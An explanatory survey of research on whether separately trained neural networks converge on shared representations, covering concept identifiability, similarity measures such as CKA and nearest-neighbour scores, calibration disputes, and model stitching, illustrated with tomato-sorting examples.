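# Shared representations in learned systems, the identifiability of human concepts, and the difference between predicting a concept and pursuing it

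## Background: representations, concepts and three separate questions

In machine learning, a representation is a function that assigns each input a list of numbers inside a system. The system learns this function during training, so two systems with different designs and data could learn quite different ones, but separately trained systems often organise their inputs in similar ways. Researchers in machine learning, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind disagree about how far the similarity goes, whether human concepts can be found within the shared structure, and whether a system that contains such a concept would act on it.

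Suppose two machines sort tomatoes, one with a camera and the other with an odour sensor, and each learns to predict how ripe a tomato is. The first question is whether their internal structures match, so that tomatoes that count as alike in one machine also count as alike in the other. The second is whether some quantity inside either machine is the human concept "ripe", or only something that usually goes with ripeness, such as the number of days since flowering. The third is whether a robot made by attaching an arm to one of the machines would seek ripe tomatoes or merely red ones.

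### Inside a sorter

Each sorter is a neural network, which is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and passes the new list on. The first list comes from the sensor (brightness values or molecule concentrations), and the last is a single number, the predicted ripeness. The layers in between are called hidden layers. The weights start out random. During training, the network processes sensor readings from thousands of tomatoes whose ripeness somebody has already measured, and an algorithm repeatedly shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the prediction error. Nobody specifies what the hidden layers should compute.

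The list of numbers at a hidden layer for one tomato is a vector. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, characterise a representation by the similarity structure of its vectors, meaning how alike it makes each pair of inputs, and not by the numbers themselves. A small case shows why. Suppose that each sorter has only two numbers in its hidden layer, so that every tomato is a point in a plane:

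| Tomato | Camera sorter | Odour sorter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) |
| Half-ripe | (4, 2) | (−2, 4) |
| Ripe | (4, 6) | (−6, 4) |

Rotating the camera sorter's points a quarter turn about the origin, which takes (x, y) to (−y, x), gives the odour sorter's points. The rotation changes all six coordinates but preserves the distances between points, so the two sorters share a structure. In both columns, the green tomato is 3 units from the half-ripe one, the half-ripe one is 4 units from the ripe one, and the green and ripe ones are 5 units apart.

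To find out whether the vectors carry information about ripeness, a researcher can train a probe, a small model that reads some property off another system's internal representation. Let ripeness be 0 for the green tomato, 3 for the half-ripe and 7 for the ripe. On the camera sorter, the probe "add the two coordinates and subtract 3" gets all three right. On the odour sorter the same probe gives −4, −1 and −5, which makes the ripe tomato the least ripe of the lot. The probe that works there is "second coordinate minus first, minus 3". (Three tomatoes are far too few to test a probe, incidentally. With two weights and a constant to adjust, it could fit any three scores whatever, including the tomatoes' prices. Only tomatoes that played no part in fitting it can show that it has found something.)

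Someone still has to find the rotation. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, show that this takes as many shared examples as the vectors have dimensions, provided that the examples' vectors span the space. The result applies to an idealised setting where two networks agree up to a rotation, counting mirror images as rotations. Here, two tomatoes that both machines have measured would be enough. Their larger claim is that, under stated conditions, joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs) must learn representations that differ only by a rotation. Proofs of this sort are contested, and *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026) argues that one of them is vacuous.

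The camera registers light and the odour sensor registers molecules, so neither measures ripeness directly. A person would use ripeness to explain why a certain colour and a certain smell tend to go together. This makes ripeness a latent variable, which is a quantity included in a model to explain the observations but not itself observed. A latent variable is identifiable when the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to a specified set of harmless changes such as relabelling or rotation.

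Whether a change to a representation is harmless depends on what one wants to know. Rotation preserves distances but can change what each axis measures. Suppose one axis of the plane tracked sugar and the other tracked softness. After a 30-degree rotation, each coordinate would be a mix of the two, and the distances alone would not be enough to identify the original axes. A theorem that recovers a representation "up to rotation" can therefore show whether two systems match but leave open which direction, if any, should be called "ripe".

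### What it takes to have a concept

Whether a sorter has the concept "ripe" also depends on what a concept is, which philosophers dispute. According to the survey *Concepts* (Margolis and Laurence, 2023), the default position in cognitive science is that concepts are mental particulars, items in the head that make up thoughts roughly as words make up sentences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science compares these items to data packets in an optical fibre, which are physical things that carry content. On this view, the sorter has the concept if some state inside it carries the content "ripe".

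A rival view takes a concept to be an ability. To have the concept "cat" is to be able to tell cats from non-cats and to draw certain inferences about them. Much of the motivation for this view is scepticism about explaining concepts by mental images or symbols. Michael Dummett argued that if an image or a symbol comes to mind, one still has to ask what makes it stand for cats, so it explains nothing. Critics reply that the ability view has trouble explaining how people can think an unbounded number of new thoughts, which is easy to explain if thoughts have reusable parts. On the ability view, a tomato sorter would have only part of the concept "ripe", because it can tell ripe tomatoes from unripe ones but can't infer that a ripe tomato will bruise easily or soon rot.

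Inference matters even more in what psychologists call the theory theory, which holds that a concept gets its content from its role in a body of beliefs, much as "mass" gets its content from its role in physics. The evidence comes from cases where a thing's appearance doesn't match its category. When told about a dog that a surgeon has altered to look like a raccoon, most people, including children, say it is still a dog. But no two people hold quite the same beliefs, so it is hard to see how, on this theory, any two people could share a concept. The difficulty would be greater for two machines with different sensors.

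Some philosophers hold instead that concepts are abstract objects, the meanings that words express. Christopher Peacocke, who defends a version of this view, says that the same concept may have different mental representations in different individuals. If he is right, the camera sorter and the odour sorter could share a concept even if their internal structures did not match at all.

Margolis and Laurence argue that the dispute over what concepts are is not only about a word, because the parties disagree about what explains thought. A broad working definition is enough here: a concept is a way of grouping things that supports sorting, inference and planning.

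Machine learning usually works with a simpler notion of a concept. High-level concepts in deep networks often behave like approximately linear directions in the space of vectors, according to *How are linear representations learned?* (2026). In the camera sorter, the "ripeness direction" would be the one along which both coordinates rise together. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) traces the idea to work by Paul Smolensky in 1986. It also recalls a lesson from that decade, that training tends to spread information over many overlapping units, so one has to transform the coordinates before reading off a variable. Likewise, neither coordinate in the toy sorter gives the ripeness alone, because the first is 4 for both the half-ripe and the ripe tomato, and the second is 2 for both the green and the half-ripe.

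A direction of this kind is much less than a concept in the broad sense. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) lists thirteen things that people and machines do with concepts and rates ten mathematical frameworks by how directly each supports them. Geometry, the language of vectors and directions, naturally supports five: similarity, categorisation, discrimination, analogy and learning. Inference, communication and grounding (the connection of a concept to something outside the conceptual system, such as perception) need extra machinery, and the remaining five fall in between. The ratings are one author's judgement, and they cover what each framework supports without additions, not everything it could be extended to support. They still suggest that a researcher who has found a ripeness direction needs to find more to explain how a system draws inferences about ripeness,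 communicates about it or connects it to perception.

### From shared structure to human concepts

Two hypotheses dominate discussion of the subject. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that neural networks trained with different objectives on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth developed the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is that many kinds of mind in the same world will learn roughly the same high-level concepts, including most human ones.

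The Platonic hypothesis bears on whether structures match, and even on that question it has limits. Huh and colleagues note that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, and that two models with access to fundamentally different information cannot reach identical representations. In the tomato example, the camera registers the lighting in the packing shed, which no odour sensor could recover. Huh and colleagues also restrict their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, since a narrow system may do better with a shortcut. Two machines that only grade tomatoes are very narrow systems, so the hypothesis gives no strong reason to expect them to match. For larger networks, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) finds that agreement about which items are near neighbours survives a statistical correction that removes most of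 the apparent global agreement. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that global convergence remains an open question.

Even if the two sorters matched perfectly, neither would necessarily contain the concept "ripe". Both might instead track days since flowering, which affects colour and smell alike and predicts ripeness well in an ordinary summer. Landau and Keren (2026) make the general point in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that measures of alignment compare how two systems arrange their inputs, and that even identical arrangements do not determine what a given state stands for. They add that philosophers do not usually count a state as representing a feature of the world just because it varies with that feature. The state must also play the right role in the system that uses it.

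The natural abstraction hypothesis is bolder, because it mentions human concepts outright. Erik, Leon and Lawrence, in *Natural Abstractions*, break it into parts that could be true or false separately. One part is that a large class of systems draws on the same small stock of information. They give the example of a rotating gear: one system might track its speed, another its temperature, but none tracks the thermal motion of a particular atom. That alone would not pick out speed and temperature as the concepts, since a system could just as well track some weighted sum of the two, and there are infinitely many weighted sums. So a further part of the hypothesis is that the abstractions in actual use form a roughly discrete set, with speed and temperature in it and arbitrary mixtures left out. That humans and machine-learning models both belong to the class is yet another claim, and it needs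 its own evidence. (Wentworth's mathematical candidates for such abstractions include what he calls natural latents.)

The human part looks like the weak point for tomatoes. A cook who wants fried green tomatoes, a grower who has to ship the crop a thousand miles and a child eating from the vine each call a tomato ripe at a different stage. Sugar content may well be a natural abstraction, but "ripe" depends partly on us, to the extent that it means "ready for what we want it for".

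### From predicting ripeness to picking ripe fruit

Now grant that a sorter does contain a variable that is the human concept "ripe", by whatever standard one likes. The robot built on it may still go after red tomatoes. Its network can hold a redness variable next to the ripeness variable, and if every ripe tomato in the training greenhouse was red and every unripe one green, an arm controller that used either variable would have earned the same reward. Redness is then a proxy: something that went along with the intended concept in training and can come apart from it later. Predictive accuracy about a concept is how reliably a system tells where the concept applies. Goal-directedness toward a concept is the degree to which a system's choices bring about what the concept describes, including when circumstances change. (Philosophers discuss a related contrast, between belief and desire, under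 the name "direction of fit".)

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) quantifies a closely related idea. It measures how much better than chance one can predict a system's choices by assuming the system optimises for a given goal, allowing for imperfect skill. In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes toward the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, and one that always does so scores 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2), the maximum for a single choice between two options.

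The same arithmetic applies to a robot that chooses between two tomatoes, one ripe and one not, and always takes the red one. In the training greenhouse, where the red tomato is always the ripe one, it scores 0.69 for both the goal "red" and the goal "ripe", so we can't tell from its behaviour there which goal it has. If, in half of the choices, the ripe tomato is instead a variety that stays green and the unripe one is painted red, the score for "red" is still 0.69. The score for "ripe" drops to zero, because the robot now takes the ripe tomato exactly half the time. But the measure also gives the maximum score to a system that reliably avoids a goal, so if all the choices were of the new kind, the score for "ripe" would return to 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could add a minus sign in such cases. Goal-directedness as defined above requires the sign, because a robot that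 avoids ripe tomatoes isn't bringing about the goal "ripe".

They also prove that a system scores zero for any goal that its choices cannot affect. A sorter that only prints a ripeness estimate cannot affect whether tomatoes ripen, so its goal-directedness toward ripe tomatoes is zero, however accurate its estimates are. It might score highly for the goal of printing the correct number.

Writers on natural abstractions also distinguish representing a concept from pursuing it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on AI safety, describes the hopeful case in which human values turn out to be natural abstractions that AI systems represent simply. Even then, someone has to locate the abstraction inside the system and, as a separate step, form a goal from it.

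A system can also pursue a concept without an inner variable that stands for it. Margolis and Laurence recount Daniel Dennett's example of a chess computer that we can sensibly describe as thinking it should get its queen out early, although nothing in its program has that content. A robot might likewise come back with ripe tomatoes every time by following a long list of rules about stems, months and seed packets, none of which stands for ripeness.

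## Measurements of similarity between trained networks

The two tomato sorters matched exactly, up to a rotation. Real networks don't match that well, and their layers often differ in size, so researchers compute a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how closely two representations agree. Much of the dispute over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is about these scores. They measure different kinds of agreement, and some are high even for networks that have nothing in common.

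### Similarity matrices and three scores

All the common scores start from a similarity matrix. To build one, a researcher runs n inputs through a network and measures how similar the network's representations of each pair of inputs are. The results form an n × n matrix, whose entries may be distances or inner products (the sum of the products of two vectors' corresponding coordinates). Its size depends only on the number of inputs, so a researcher can compare a layer of 300 numbers with a layer of 4,000. To compare a vision model with a language model, the researcher computes one matrix from captioned images and the other from their captions, treating each image and its caption as the same input.

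Suppose that two networks each assign a single number to six fruits:

| Fruits | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Two tomatoes | 0 and 1 | 10 and 11 |
| Two plums | 10 and 11 | 0 and 1 |
| Two pears | 20 and 21 | 20 and 21 |

Both networks put each fruit right beside the other one of its kind. They disagree about which kind lies in the middle.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the whole tables. One subtracts the average vector from every vector (the centring), computes the inner products, multiplies the two tables entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the overall size of each table makes a perfect match score 1. If K and L are the two tables,

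CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²).

This version, with plain inner products, is called linear CKA. Rotating either representation, or stretching it equally in all directions, does not change the result. When each network represents an input with a single number, linear CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation coefficient. The correlation between the two networks above is 0.50, so their CKA is 0.25.

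Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, uses only the order of the distances. It ranks the distances between all pairs of inputs within each network, then computes the correlation between the two sets of ranks. For the six fruits, which form 15 pairs, the RSA score is 0.32.

The mutual nearest-neighbour score uses even less information. It is the share of each input's k nearest neighbours that the two networks have in common, averaged over all inputs. With k = 1, the fruit networks score 1, because each fruit's nearest neighbour is the other of its kind in both networks. With k = 2, they score 0.5, because each fruit's second-nearest neighbour differs between the networks. The same two networks can therefore correctly score 1, 0.5, 0.32 or 0.25, depending on the measure.

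Unrelated networks share some nearest neighbours by chance. Suppose there are 1,024 inputs, and we compare one input's ten nearest neighbours in network A with its ten nearest in network B. If the networks are unrelated, each of B's ten has a 10 in 1,023 chance of being among A's. The expected overlap is 10 × 10/1,023, or about 0.098 neighbours, and dividing by ten gives a score of 0.0098. Gröger and colleagues prove the general formula for this chance level, k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n is the number of inputs. With 1,000,000 inputs and the same k, the chance level is 10/999,999, or about 0.00001. Unlike the chance level for CKA, it doesn't depend on how many numbers each network uses per input.

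### The original measurements

Huh and colleagues give three reasons to expect representations to grow more alike. The more tasks a network is trained on, the fewer representations are good enough for all of them. Larger networks can get closer to the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency is stronger in larger networks. Huh and colleagues add a mathematical argument about an idealised world. These arguments lead to the empirical prediction that similarity should rise with scale and competence.

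Their vision test used 78 models that differed in architecture, training objective and training data. One was untrained, with random weights. They grouped the models by average performance on a benchmark of varied image tasks, then used the neighbour score with k = 10 on photographs of places to measure similarity within each group. The stronger models resembled one another more than the weaker ones did. Strong models might also share more of their design and training than weak ones do, and grouping by performance does not show whether the resemblance comes from their strength or from these shared features.

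Similarity between vision and language models is harder to explain by shared design. Huh and colleagues used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions to compare which captions a language model represented as neighbours with which images a vision model represented as neighbours. Agreement rose roughly linearly with the language model's ability to predict text. Models from the CLIP family, which learn from images and text together, aligned better with language models, but lost some of that alignment after further training on image classification alone. Language models that aligned more closely with vision models also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics.

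The highest score, however, was 0.16, meaning that the two models typically shared one or two of an item's ten nearest neighbours. This score is about 16 times the chance level but far below the maximum of 1. Huh and colleagues say they don't know whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference still to be explained.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" reports that CKA, the first measure tried, showed only a very weak trend towards alignment, even among models of the same modality (the same kind of data, such as images). The paper then switches to nearest neighbours, arguing that CKA is too strict because exactly how an orange compares with Bill Gates may not matter much. The trend became clearer as k, the number of neighbours, got smaller. The argument for switching is sensible, but the new measure was chosen after the first had shown little, which leaves some doubt about whether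 the trend reflects the networks or the choice of measure.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also discusses limits on how far its claim extends. A caption leaves out most of a picture, and in a preliminary test, longer, more detailed captions raised the agreement between vision and language models, which suggests that missing information accounts for some of the gap. The same convergence was not evident in robotics, where hardware is slow and data are scarce. The paper also gives a sociological explanation for convergence. Researchers often try to build systems that reason as people do, and they favour designs that run well on available chips. Networks could grow alike for those reasons even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

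### How wide and deep networks inflate a score

According to Gröger and colleagues, CKA has a more basic problem than strictness. It rises with the width of a network (the number of dimensions in a layer), whether or not the networks share anything. In a space with very many dimensions, random vectors have nearly equal lengths and lie almost at right angles to each other. The similarity matrix then has large numbers along the diagonal, where each input is compared with itself, and small numbers elsewhere. Any two such matrices are similar, so their CKA is high.

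Suppose the data are purely random, with every coordinate an independent, normally distributed number. Linear CKA is then roughly d/(n − 1 + d), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of inputs. With 1,024 inputs and 1,024 dimensions, it is about 0.5. With eight dimensions per input, the top of the range that Gröger and colleagues studied, it is about 0.89. Coordinates in real networks are far from independent, so their baseline should be lower, but it still isn't zero. Large width also inflates the scores of networks that do share something. In a simple statistical model, Gröger and colleagues prove that linear CKA tends to 1 as width grows with the number of inputs held fixed, however weak the true agreement.

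Depth inflates similarity scores in a second way. Nobody knows in advance which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so researchers usually compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 comparisons and two 40-layer networks give 1,600, and the highest of 1,600 scores tends to be higher by chance than the highest of 144. Larger networks are usually both wider and deeper, so a plot of CKA against capability could slope upwards even if the networks' representations were not converging.

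The correction is to shuffle. Keep network A's vectors in order, randomly reassign network B's vectors to the inputs and compute the score again. The shuffling destroys any real correspondence and leaves the width and the number of inputs as they were, so the new score shows what chance alone produces. With 200 shuffles and the real score there are 201 numbers. Gröger and colleagues take the 191st from the bottom as a threshold, which unrelated networks exceed at most 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

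(score − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the score falls below the threshold. A raw CKA of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. To correct for depth, one applies the same shuffle to all layers of network B, searches for the best pair of layers again and uses that maximum as the chance score. Correcting each pair of layers separately is not enough, as they show with synthetic networks, because the search for a maximum still favours deep ones.

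Gröger and colleagues then went back to the 1,024 Wikipedia pairs and compared 12 language models with 17 vision models, which makes 204 pairs. Before calibration, linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the capability of the language model. Afterwards the correlation was 0.45. For Procrustes distance, which measures how well one representation fits the other after the best rotation, it fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the mutual nearest-neighbour score it stayed near 0.85. (These are correlations with capability. The neighbour scores themselves remain low.)

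A correlation of 0.45 shows some relationship but no longer supports a clear trend. Gröger and colleagues also tried a form of CKA that counts only points close to each other, and found no agreement after calibration. So the networks share neighbours but not the distances to them. The researchers call the remaining claim, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhood relationships, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. It is weaker than the Platonic hypothesis because two networks with the same overall geometry would automatically have the same neighbours.

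Similarity scores can provide evidence for or against convergence but cannot prove it, because there is no true scale of similarity to check them against. Shuffling the inputs assumes that they are interchangeable. If a collection held fifty pictures of one cathedral, for example, a researcher would have to shuffle within groups.

### What happens in a larger collection

Whether ten nearest neighbours count as "local" depends on how many items there are to choose from. Among 1,024 assorted Wikipedia pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicle, so a vision model and a language model will both pick it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two models can make different but reasonable choices when there are millions of candidates. For example, the vision model may pick a car in the same pose, while the language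 model picks a caption about the same make of car.

To measure the effect, they kept the 1,024 items as queries and enlarged the collection from which each query's neighbours were drawn. They mainly compared DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels, with OpenLLaMA, a language model. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 in the original collection to 0.008 in a collection of 15 million. With k = 1, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. When they instead set k to 1% of the collection, the score stayed stable.

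The chance level also falls as the collection grows, and 0.008 is still far above it. Koepke and colleagues accept this but say it misses the point, because identical representations would agree on neighbours at every scale. Networks of the same modality come much closer to that standard. In the same enlarged collections, pairs such as two OpenLLaMA models, or DINOv2 and the image half of CLIP, kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Two sizes of one language model are an easy case, but DINOv2 and CLIP were trained on different objectives. So the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the collapse in scores between vision and language networks.

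The calibrated results should therefore be read as measurements of coarse neighbourhoods, because Gröger and colleagues used the nearest 10 of 1,024 items, or about 1%, a size that Koepke and colleagues call coarse. At that size, two items can count as neighbours just because both show buildings. In a collection of a million items, stronger language models agree better with DINOv2 if one uses the nearest 1%, but hardly any better if one keeps k at 10.

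Koepke and colleagues also tested whether agreement with DINOv2 kept rising as language models became stronger. They measured 55 language models on the original 1,024 pairs, including recent models stronger than any Huh and colleagues had used. On four tests of reasoning and knowledge, the newer models departed from the earlier trend line and their agreement with DINOv2 levelled out. The earlier line's R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for doing no better than the average, ranged from −1.75 to −0.58. Excluding models with later training in following instructions or reasoning did not improve the fit. The line held in part for two measures closer to ordinary text prediction, with R² of 0.30 and 0.49, so the trend may depend on how a language model's strength is measured. The only vision model used was DINOv2, in four sizes, and the result could differ if the vision model improved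 along with the language model.

Another of their experiments casts doubt on both the hypothesis and the neighbour score. In real data, an image has many valid captions and a caption fits many images. When they added generated captions for each image, or generated images for each caption, the standard neighbour scores fell, including those based on the nearest 1%. Part of this drop occurs because the added items make one set more crowded than the other, so a low neighbour score on such data need not mean that two models organise the world differently.

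Koepke and colleagues compared the models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, with long machine-written captions. They measured the agreement between vision and language models as a share of the agreement between two vision models. This share was 83 to 92% on CKA but only 51 to 58% on RSA. Linear CKA gives most weight to the few directions along which the vectors vary most, whereas RSA uses the ordering of all the distances. When they kept only the three strongest directions in each model, RSA between vision and language rose to 0.75, and adding the rest brought it down to 0.55. The remaining directions aren't noise, since each model's own ordering of distances depends on them consistently. Longer captions raised agreement only up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the gap.

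The ceiling depends on which vision models are compared. Two models of the same family have an RSA of about 0.95, and two of different families about 0.82, so a score of 0.55 is 58% of the first ceiling or 67% of the second. Some results are also hard to fit into a division between shared coarse structure and unshared fine structure. Within single ImageNet classes, where one would expect the least agreement, RSA between vision and language reached 77 to 85% of the vision ceiling, well above the figure for the whole set.

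### Shared relations and shared distances

Another weakness of contrasting neighbour scores with CKA is that the two measures differ in two ways. A neighbour score is local and records only which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. If one holds up and the other doesn't, the cause could be the scale or what is compared. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate these explanations by testing all four combinations of scale and type of comparison.

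They used the neighbour score to measure local relations and the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the items, to measure global ones. It is built by linking the two closest items, then the next closest pair not already connected through other links, and so on until all the items are connected. A tree of n items has n − 1 links. The score is the share of these links that two networks' trees have in common, regardless of the links' lengths. In the fruit example, both trees link the two tomatoes, the two plums and the two pears, but they differ in the two links that join the kinds, so the score is 3/5.

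On the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, every pair scored significantly above chance on both measures after calibration, and both scores generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968. You et al. conclude that shared relations extend to global structure, but the tree is less global than this suggests. If no two distances are equal, the tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. Each such link can join at most two items to their nearest neighbours, so these links make up at least half the tree. A high overlap could come mostly from them, as it does with the fruits, which makes the strong correlation with the neighbour score less surprising.

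For distances, You and colleagues kept the same neighbours and links but gave each shared one a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 if the two networks assign the same distance (after rescaling), and it shrinks as the distances diverge:

weight = exp(−|log of distance in A − log of distance in B| / τ).

The number τ sets the tolerance for differences between distances. If two distances differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 at τ = 1, 0.39 at τ = 0.1, and below 0.0001 at τ = 0.01. The local score fell to 85.6% of its original value at τ = 1 and to 5.8% at τ = 0.01. The global score fell to 83.0% and 5.5%, respectively.

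Some of this fall comes from the formula, which penalizes any mismatch more at stricter settings. More informatively, the rise with model size also flattened at both scales as the tolerance shrank. Local and global scores behaved almost identically until the strictest settings, where 89.7% of pairs remained significant on the local measure and 40.2% on the global one. Replacing straight-line distance with one adapted to the local spread of the data gave the same pattern, as did 143 pairs of video and text models.

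This casts doubt on a simple division in which local structure converges and global structure doesn't. The objection about collection size still applies, because You and colleagues used the usual 1,024 pairs with k = 10. They also point out that a spanning tree captures only one kind of global relation.

### Why neighbours might match when distances do not

One explanation starts from the idea, mentioned earlier, that concepts are roughly directions in a network's space. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suppose that every object has a small number of attributes out of a very large stock. A tomato might be red, round and edible. A network represents the tomato by adding up one direction for each attribute, with some weight on each, plus noise:

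vector = directions × (attributes present × their weights) + noise.

The object alone determines which attributes are present, while the directions, weights and noise depend on the network and how it was trained. Two objects that share many attributes will be close together in any good network, so different networks will tend to give an object the same neighbours. The exact distance between two objects depends on the weights and the angles between directions, which may differ between networks. Bangachev and colleagues prove a version of this, provided that the directions are nearly at right angles to each other and the noise is small.

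If the model is right, isolating the attributes should make networks look more alike. Bangachev and colleagues tried this with sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite each vector as a combination of a few directions from a long list (here 16,384). They compared 30 representations from text, image, language and combined image-text models. With k = 10 on samples of 1,000 captioned photographs, the sparse versions usually agreed more than the original vectors did, especially when the models worked with different kinds of data. The exceptions were mostly pairs of models of the same kind. Masked autoencoders, vision models trained to fill in missing parts of pictures, had looked like outliers in both the original measurements and this one, but most of their disagreement with other models disappeared in the sparse versions.

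Subtracting each model's average vector, a crude correction, raised the agreement for every pair of models. Noise also seems to affect agreement. Agreement between language models and text-embedding models (which turn a text into a single vector) was higher for common words than for rare ones. It fell almost linearly as one over the square root of a word's frequency increased, which is how sampling error normally behaves. Some of the distance from a perfect score may therefore be ordinary estimation error, a possibility Huh and colleagues had left open. This result doesn't show how much of the gap between vision and language is due to such error.

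The explanation is limited by the methods used to test it. The largest models in these experiments had 4 billion parameters (adjustable weights), while the largest current ones have more than a trillion, according to Bangachev and colleagues. Sparse autoencoders have known faults, including that they don't always find the same units. Samples of 1,000 items with k = 10 again test coarse neighbourhoods.

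Bangachev and colleagues also dispute Gröger and colleagues' account of width. Real representations are highly structured, so a theorem about independent random numbers may have little relevance to them. A wider network has more room to keep its attribute directions apart, and on their model this makes it truly more similar to other networks. In support, they find that learned directions get closer to right angles as width grows, while whole vectors do not. This is a good objection to the random-vector explanation but a weaker one to the correction, because shuffling keeps the real vectors and their structure and removes only the agreement that persists when the pairing is random. If wide networks were more alike in their global geometry, calibrated CKA should detect at least some of that similarity.

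### Models that predict what happens next

Most of these measurements compare finished networks, so they can't show whether training on a common task makes representations more similar. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tracked representations during training. They studied world models, which predict how an environment will change when an agent acts in it. Each model combined a vision network with fixed weights and a predictor that learned to forecast the vision network's next output. They tested different vision networks with the same predictor design in five simulated environments, including a maze, a pushing task and a rope.

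They used the predictor built on the smallest DINOv2 as the reference, because it planned best overall, and measured how many neighbours the other predictors shared with it at several points in training. They averaged over layers, which avoids the inflated scores that come from picking the most similar layer. Predictors built on other sizes of DINOv2 were similar to the reference from early on. Those built on SigLIP, which learned from images with text, and on a masked autoencoder were less similar at first but became more similar in most environments. All of these vision networks are transformers. The predictor built on a ResNet, an older design that scans an image with small filters, remained dissimilar to the reference.

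Li and colleagues tested whether the predictors had only inherited their similarity from the vision networks beneath them. After one pass through the training data, the predictors were usually less similar to each other than the vision networks were. By the tenth pass they had often become more similar again, generally without moving closer to their own vision networks. Learning to predict the same environment therefore seems to have produced some new similarity.

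The ResNet case is harder to interpret because poor planning doesn't seem to fully explain why its predictor failed to converge. The predictor was generally worse at planning, with 26% success on the pushing task against 90% for the reference model. In the maze, however, it succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than the three larger DINOv2 versions (72 to 74%), and its representation still did not approach the reference. Competence at a narrow task evidently doesn't require the shared structure. This agrees with Huh and colleagues, who limited their claim to systems that perform well on many tasks. The experiment is also an easy test of convergence, because it used one kind of data and one predictor design, and each comparison was within the same environment.

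### Which convergence is left

Several of the apparent contradictions come from confusing how similar two networks are with whether similarity grows as networks become more capable. Only growth counts as convergence. Gröger and colleagues find that calibration removes most of the trend in CKA, while Koepke and colleagues find that calibrated CKA between vision and language is more than four fifths of the vision ceiling. Both findings can be right if weak and strong models all share the same few broad directions. The two studies also used different collections and captions of very different lengths.

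Other differences between the studies' findings are real. Gröger and colleagues say that networks come to share local neighbourhoods, while Koepke and colleagues say that between vision and language this holds only for coarse neighbourhoods. Koepke and colleagues have the better evidence, because theirs is the only one of these studies that varied the size of the collection into the millions. The ImageNet results also count somewhat against the view of You and colleagues that relations are shared globally and distances are not. RSA uses only the order of distances, yet it still falls well short of the ceiling. A spanning tree over n items has n − 1 links, while the ordering covers all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two networks could agree on much of the tree and disagree about most of the other pairs. Nobody has yet run the spanning-tree measure on a collection large enough to tell whether the agreement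 would hold at that scale.

Separately trained networks place items of the same general kind together far more often than expected by chance, even when one network learned from images and the other from text. This broad agreement remains after calibration, and it stays stable in collections of millions of items as long as the neighbourhood is about 1% of the collection. Networks trained on the same kind of data also share finer neighbourhoods. Agreement on exact distances has not held up in any comparison of vision with language.

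The evidence that this broad agreement grows with capability is good for the language models that Huh and colleagues tested and mixed for later ones. The agreement may have levelled off because little coarse structure was left to share, because the vision model stayed the same, or because reasoning tests measure something that has little to do with how a network arranges pictures and captions. The published measurements don't show which explanation is correct.

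## Experiments that join or translate networks

Similarity scores compare how two networks arrange the same inputs. A more demanding test is to run one network on the other's vectors. If the networks share structure, a simple conversion should turn one's vectors into vectors the other can use.

### Joining two networks with a stitch

Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced model stitching in 2015. The researcher takes two trained networks, A and B, cuts each at some layer, and joins the first layers of A to the last layers of B with a small new layer, the stitch:

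joined network(x) = last layers of B (stitch (first layers of A (x))).

In the simplest version, the stitch is a linear map, and training changes only the stitch. If the joined network does about as well as B did alone, the two networks count as stitchable at the point where they were joined. In 2021 Yamini Bansal, Preetum Nakkiran and Boaz Barak found that networks trained under similar settings can often be stitched with almost no loss of accuracy.

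Mai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era*, tried the same with large vision models that differ in both data and training objective, mainly DINOv2, which learned from images alone, and SigLIP2, which also learned from text. Their stitch was a small two-layer network, which is more flexible than a linear map. The training method had a large effect, so a stitch can fail because of how it is trained rather than because of the networks it joins. When they joined DINOv2 to SigLIP2 at layer 2 of 24 and trained the stitch only on the labels of a satellite-image task, accuracy was 25.1%, compared with 46.7% and 53.5% for simple classifiers on the two original networks. Accuracy rose to 51.7% when they first trained the stitch to reproduce SigLIP2's final output and then trained it on the labels.

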